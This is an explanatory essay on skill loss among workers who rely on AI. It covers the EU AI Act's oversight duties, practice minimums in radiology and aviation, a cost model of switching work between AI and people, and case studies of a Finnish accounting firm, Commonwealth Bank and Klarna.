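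An IBM survey of 8,800 employees, reported by People Matters, found that 60 percent were concerned that AI was weakening their skills. Three-quarters of those, or 45 percent of all the employees, thought the loss had already begun. Of 1,500 senior personnel executives, 46 percent called it a major concern. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI. People can also badly misjudge AI's effects on their own work, as did the programmers who wrongly thought it had made them faster.

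The IBM survey is more useful on how companies divide work between people and AI, because executives can know this without testing anyone. Only 26 percent of organisations clearly defined which tasks people led, which AI assisted with and which AI carried out. The rest would struggle to say how much unaided practice their staff still get.

Some companies have set aside time for work without AI. Goel and colleagues describe an Indian bank where every business and support function holds a session without AI on the first Friday of each month. Staff discuss case studies, work on design problems and review their teams' work. The bank clearly pays for this time, but the exercises are general, so a loan officer could attend every session without ever assessing a loan unaided.

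### What the rules require

A rule that applied to every employer would make it harder for some to save money by hiring people others had trained. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on human skill in AI-assisted work. It covers "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, recruitment and AI in many medical devices.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires oversight to be assigned to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

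Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A bank or hospital should therefore check the current legal text before relying on the original dates. A separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI took effect in February 2025, but it does not cover their ability to work without it.

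Neither article requires a test of unaided skill. An employer could argue that a loan officer is competent because they have a finance degree and took a course on the software, even if they haven't assessed a loan without it for five years. A regulator might reject that argument, but the Act sets no limit on how long ago an overseer last did the work.

Professional rules are more specific about recent practice. Under US federal rules, a doctor who interprets mammograms must read at least 960 every two years. A doctor who falls short must read up to 240 under supervision before working independently again. Britain's breast-screening programme expects at least 5,000 a year, about ten times as many. At six cancers per thousand scans, the American minimum would include about three cancers a year and the British one about 30. A difference this large suggests that regulators do not know how much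 practice is enough.

These minimums count scans whether or not software marked them first, so a radiologist could meet either minimum without ever searching an unmarked image. The American rules also require clinics to compare doctors' findings with patients' later results, but if the doctors use AI, the comparison measures their assisted performance. The rules for nuclear operators and airline pilots likewise count shifts and landings rather than unaided work.

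None of these rules requires a regular test of whether someone can do the whole job without automation. The aviation rules come closest. American airline pilots must practise some manoeuvres by hand in training, but they may use automation for much of their proficiency checks.

Regulators could keep the mammography minimum at 960 scans but require doctors to record their own reading of some of them before seeing the software's marks. Each radiologist in the reading unit would already record about 1,670 such readings in two years.

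## What it costs to change how much is delegated

An organisation will later have reasons to change how much work it delegates to machines. The software may improve, the supplier may raise its price, or a regulator may ask for more human review. Moving work from people to machines, or back, has a one-time adjustment cost on top of the yearly cost of doing the work. When people lose skill, moving work back to them costs more, so an organisation may keep a machine it would otherwise have replaced.

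### The costs in each direction

Suppose a small insurer employs six people to assess claims and is considering AI software that could do most of their work. The costs of giving work to the software would differ from the costs of returning it to people.

| Delegating more | Delegating less |
|---|---|
| Connecting the software to the insurer's records and testing it on old claims | Recruiting assessors |
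| Redesigning the work, including who handles unusual claims | Retraining the assessors who stayed |
| Severance pay for assessors who leave | Rebuilding lost routines, such as checklists and second opinions |
| Slower work while staff learn the new system | Slower work and more mistakes while people relearn the old one |

Licence fees and salaries don't belong in this table because the insurer pays them every year. Slower work can be either kind of cost. The extra hours assessors need while they relearn the job are an adjustment cost. If even a well-practised assessor takes longer than the software, the extra time is a yearly cost of using people.

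Taking work back from AI tends to get harder with time. After one year, most of the assessors may still work for the insurer and need only a refresher. After ten years, the insurer may have nobody left who can teach the job. When the US Navy restored training in celestial navigation, it still had officers who knew how to do it.

### Planned changes and sudden takeovers

An insurer that gives itself a year to return claims assessment to people can recruit, train and test assessors before it switches off the software. If the software fails on a Monday morning, the insurer has only its existing staff, because no recruitment budget could provide more trained assessors by Tuesday. If it receives 300 claims a day and the available staff can assess 60, 1,200 claims will be waiting after five working days.

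As with the reading unit's urgent head scans, the outcome then depends on how many people are ready to start. A long list of former employees might make a planned return cheap without helping much on the first day.

A sudden failure can lead to a planned change. If an insurer's software supplier goes bankrupt, the insurer needs a fallback for the first weeks and must then decide whether to rebuild its team or buy other software.

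### Deriving the range of inaction

A manager deciding on a planned change can compare its one-time cost with the yearly gain. Let *a* be the machine's yearly advantage in dollars, meaning the value of its work minus the value of people's work, after subtracting the running costs of each. It is negative when people would do better. Let *r* be the discount rate, the yearly return the organisation could earn by using its money elsewhere. If the organisation expects the advantage to last indefinitely, its value today is

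*a*/(1 + *r*) + *a*/(1 + *r*)² + *a*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *a*/*r*

Let *F*_A be the cost of switching to machines and *F*_H the cost of switching back to people. Switching to machines pays if *a*/*r* is greater than *F*_A, or

*a* > *rF*_A

Switching back gains −*a* a year, so it pays if −*a*/*r* is greater than *F*_H, or

*a* < −*rF*_H

Between these limits lies the range of inaction, in which it is cheaper to leave the delegation level as it is.

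Suppose an insurer with a discount rate of 10 percent would pay $200,000 to switch from people to machines and $500,000 to switch back. It should switch to machines if they are better by more than $20,000 a year, and return to people if machines are worse by more than $50,000 a year. If machines are worse by $30,000 a year, an insurer that already uses them should keep them, because the losses have a present value of $300,000 and switching back costs $500,000. An identical insurer that still uses people should keep using people. Someone surveying the two insurers might conclude that they disagree about AI, when they differ only in whether they already use machines.

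The range is wider if the advantage won't last. A dollar a year for three years is worth $2.49 today at the same discount rate, so the insurer should switch to machines only if they are better by more than about $80,000 a year, and switch back only if they are worse by more than about $201,000 a year. A firm that expects its disappointing software to catch up in two years may be right to keep using it, although its staff will lose practice in the meantime.

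Uncertainty can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the machine is better by $30,000 this year, which is above the $20,000 limit. In a year the insurer will learn whether the lasting advantage is $70,000 or −$10,000, which it considers equally likely. Switching now is worth $100,000 on average, after the cost of the switch. Waiting a year and switching only if the advantage is $70,000 is worth $227,000 on average in today's money, so the insurer should wait, even though the simple rule is to switch now.

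The same reasoning applies to delegating part of a task. Moving from 60 to 90 percent delegation has its own one-time cost and yearly gain, and the last steps may cost more than they save. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that each improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the one before, so it is often cheapest to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They estimate that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for about 11 percent of the pay for visual tasks. Some tasks aren't worth automating at all, because developing the system would cost more than the labour it saved.

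### What skill loss adds

Suppose the insurer's remaining assessors forget much of the job and the cost of going back doubles to $1 million. The lower limit then falls from −$50,000 to −$100,000 a year. If the machine becomes $80,000 a year worse than people, the insurer will keep using it, although it would have gone back if its staff had stayed in practice.

Sometimes an organisation has to go back to working without the software whatever the cost, for instance because a regulator bans it. If the yearly chance of this is 5 percent, preventing the doubling in cost saves an average of $25,000 a year (5 percent of $500,000). If the insurer has no other use for the skill, it should pay at most that much each year for practice that prevents the doubling. The practice is worth less in the first years, because without it skills would not yet have faded enough to double the cost.

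Keeping staff practised is also worth less if the insurer can choose whether to go back. Suppose the 5 percent risk is that the machine becomes worse by $80,000 a year, which is equivalent to losing $800,000 today. An insurer with practised staff would spend $500,000 to go back, while one without them would accept the $800,000 loss because going back would cost $1 million. The practice then saves $300,000, and a 5 percent chance of that saving is worth $15,000 a year.

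An insurer that foresees a forced return should also be slower to automate in the first place. If *q* is the yearly chance of a forced and permanent return to people, switching to machines pays only if

*a* > (*r* + *q*)*F*_A + *qF*_H

The first term is larger than before because the insurer may have less time to recover what it spent on the switch. The second term is the average yearly cost of going back. With a 5 percent chance of going back, the required advantage rises from $20,000 to $55,000 a year, or to $80,000 if skill loss doubles the cost of going back. A manager who uses the simple rule would therefore automate some work that is not worth automating.

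These sums are too small to pay for much unaided work. If a standing team without AI costs the insurer $60,000 a year more than having AI do the same work, the savings from a cheaper return to human work cover at most $25,000 of it. The team would have to justify the other $35,000 through its value as a baseline, as a fallback for sudden failures, or in judging output and training successors. The savings would justify the whole cost only if the chance of a forced reversal were at least 12 percent a year.

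Few organisations appear to make this calculation. The Santander procedure does score the cost of bringing back human oversight, but Rodríguez Arias and colleagues cap that cost at €500,000, so an increase from €500,000 to €1 million would not change the score.

### Three models of switching

Three papers treat the cost of switching very differently. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models local service firms that either keep a full human team or automate part of it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who passes one project back and forth between a person and an AI agent. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models a company that assigns each task to a person or an AI, whichever costs less.

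| | Banerjee and Wang | Yan and colleagues | Banerjee and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Can differ by direction | Same fee in both directions | Negligible in the irreversibility result |
| Why work might return to people | Firms expect others to rebuild their teams | Recent errors make more errors likely | AI becomes costlier or riskier, or people become cheaper |
| Time between changes | Random, often long | Short, within a project | None |

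Banerjee and Wang's model is closest to the insurer's problem. Their cost of automating covers integration and severance, and their cost of rebuilding covers recruitment, training and the organisation's lost know-how. Firms can reconsider only at random moments, on average *ρ* times a year. A firm that turns down a switch today can make it at the next opportunity, so waiting delays the cost instead of avoiding it. The cost that matters in today's decision is therefore *rF*/(*r* + *ρ*), which is less than the full switching cost *F*.

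If keeping the full team yields a constant yearly gain *G*, the expected value of that gain until the next opportunity to reconsider is *G*/(*r* + *ρ*). Rebuilding pays if this value is at least *rF*_H/(*r* + *ρ*), and automating pays if it is at most −*rF*_A/(*r* + *ρ*). Because *r* + *ρ* cancels and the machine's advantage *a* is −*G*, the limits are the same as in the simple rule, however often firms can reconsider.

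In the full model, *G* depends on what other firms do. Workers spend part of their wages at local businesses, so each firm that automates leaves the others with fewer customers. A firm may then automate because it expects others to, even if it would gain today from keeping its team. Firms may also rebuild their teams because they expect demand to recover. Over some range of starting conditions, expectations alone determine which of these happens.

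Switching costs shrink that range. In one of the paper's illustrations, automation displaces 37.5 percent of a team. For that case, assuming a 10 percent discount rate and firms that reconsider every two years on average, the paper's formula implies that the range disappears once the combined costs of automating and rebuilding exceed about 16 percent of the team's yearly payroll, or roughly eight weeks' pay. Severance and later recruitment for over a third of a team could easily cost more. Expectations alone may therefore matter less than the basic model suggests, though Banerjee and Wang chose their values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from firms' behaviour.

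Yan and colleagues study changes on a much shorter timescale. They assume that one error by an AI agent makes further errors more likely for a while, and they find some support for this in records of coding agents, where earlier errors helped predict later ones. In their simulation, the supervisor weighs the quality of the project against the cost of human work, the risk of errors and a fee for each handoff. The supervisor learns to take over after a cluster of errors and to hand work back after a quiet period.

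Raising the handoff fee made projects more likely to stay with whoever had started them, so the share of time under human control fell in projects that began with the AI and rose in those that began with a person. This is consistent with a range of inaction, which a higher fee widens in both directions. Raising the cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value also reduced human control, from 76 to 14 percent of the time in projects that began with the AI.

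The simulated supervisor sets how likely a handoff is at any moment but not exactly when it happens, so Yan and colleagues exclude emergencies in which a person must step in at once. They also assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly and is just as capable after a long absence, so the model does not cover supervisors who have forgotten how to do the work.

Banerjee and Singh conclude that automation is irreversible under certain conditions. In their model, AI replaces a person on a task if

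*C*′ + *λR*′ < *C* + *λR*

where *C* is cost, *R* is risk, *λ* is how much the company cares about risk, and the prime marks the AI's values. If the AI becomes cheaper than the person by this measure, and its cost plus risk never rises again, the company has no reason to return to that person. The result assumes that the person's costs and the company's constraints stay fixed and that switching costs are negligible.

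With no switching costs, the range of inaction shrinks to the single point *a* = 0. The company in this model could return the work to people at any time for free, and it stays with AI only because AI remains cheaper. An organisation whose staff have lost their skills can have a more serious problem, because it may prefer people but be unable to afford the return. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that work could return to people if AI became riskier or people became more skilled. They also list larger switching costs as a possible cause, but a higher cost of going back would normally make a company stay with AI.

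None of the three models includes a cost of going back to less delegation that grows the longer people go without practice. A model that did would have to include the insurer's yearly choice between paying for practice now and risking a more expensive return later.

### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

The accountants mentioned at the start, who forgot how to do routine tasks, are the best-documented case of such a return. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described their firm, a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account after further interviews. The earlier paper says the firm used the software for over a decade, while the later one says it was used from 2008 to 2015.

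The software tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years, which is called depreciation. Finnish rules let the depreciation in a company's accounts differ from that in its tax return, and accountants must record the difference. If they don't, it can build up for years and become hard to trace.

Before 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. With the new software, they entered an asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The software calculated the amounts, recorded the differences and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also provided answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant recalled simply copying into replies. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed.

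The firm had taken some precautions. It appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others, and the software could explain its calculations. But the other accountants didn't have to attend the outside training, nobody tested their skills, and they rarely opened the explanations. One said she often stopped listening in the internal sessions because the software would handle any rule change.

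The software was still working well when the firm withdrew it. In 2015 managers wanted a single accounting system for the whole company, and the one they chose had no specific functions for fixed assets. The accountants lost useful software because of a decision about something else, much as the insurer might lose its software to a regulator's ban.

The accountants asked for the missing functions but could not list them all, because they didn't know everything the software had been doing. The colleague responsible for training the others disliked the decision and soon left, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise. The firm had looked safer than it was because one person had kept up the skill.

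Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been recording the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't realised anyone needed to. The earlier paper reports that the omission covered two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the supplier whose software it had just dropped, and they traced the differences and corrected the reports. When the head of the unit asked one of the accountants where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

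The firm had to repair both deskilling and never-skilling. One accountant had done the work by hand before the software arrived but had forgotten parts of it. Another had never done it without the software, so she was learning much of the job for the first time.

To recover, the accountants studied the law and the old software's manual. They could still open old client records in the software, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had reached its results. The firm held workshops on example cases and required outside training. Staff wrote their own manuals so that the knowledge would not depend on one person again. By mid-2017, about two years after the software was withdrawn, their skills were clearly improving. The team leader called the early period "really excruciating times", but also saw some value in having to understand the work again.

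The firm later tried to automate some of the more repetitive steps in the new system, while still expecting the accountants to understand the whole process. That level of delegation is lower than before 2015 but still well above doing everything by hand.

Neither paper gives the cost of the return, so we can't get a value for *F*_H from this case. The case does show what such a cost consists of: consultants' fees, training, and time spent writing manuals, correcting old reports and reassuring clients. Spreadsheets also take extra hours, even for an expert, but this is a separate yearly cost that the firm would have faced even with fully skilled staff. The evidence is limited because the researchers relied on people's memories and never tested their skills. The 2018 account of the change also rests mainly on three people who had used both systems.

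The managers' main mistake was not knowing how much the accountants relied on the software. They could have found out by having staff prepare one quarter's reports by hand while the software was still running and comparing the results. The missing depreciation differences would probably have shown up at once, before any client saw a wrong figure.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that a supplier gains bargaining power as its customer's staff lose skill. The range of inaction can be used to estimate roughly how much. Suppose the insurer's software is better than people by $30,000 a year and no rival supplier exists. If the staff are practised, the supplier could raise its price by up to $80,000 a year before the insurer would do better to return to people. If skill loss doubled the cost of return, the limit would rise to $130,000. An insurer can therefore benefit from being able to return to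 people cheaply, even if it never does so.

### Companies that brought people back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice system was answering calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, and offered the staff the chance to keep them.

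The bank reversed the change within weeks, before most of the skill could have faded. It seems to have misestimated *a* by expecting the voice system to take more work off its staff than it did. By reversing so quickly, it avoided most of the costs of recruitment and retraining, but not the damage to its reputation.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to reverse course. In early 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

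Klarna still delegated most of the work. In November 2025 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. It brought back human agents only on a small scale, for customers whom the assistant served badly.

Neither company said how much it cost to change course, but the cost was probably low compared with the savings. Many people can learn to answer customers' questions in a few weeks, and Klarna planned to hire such workers for flexible remote work. The Finnish accountants needed about two years to make clear progress in a much narrower skill, even with the old software's records to learn from.
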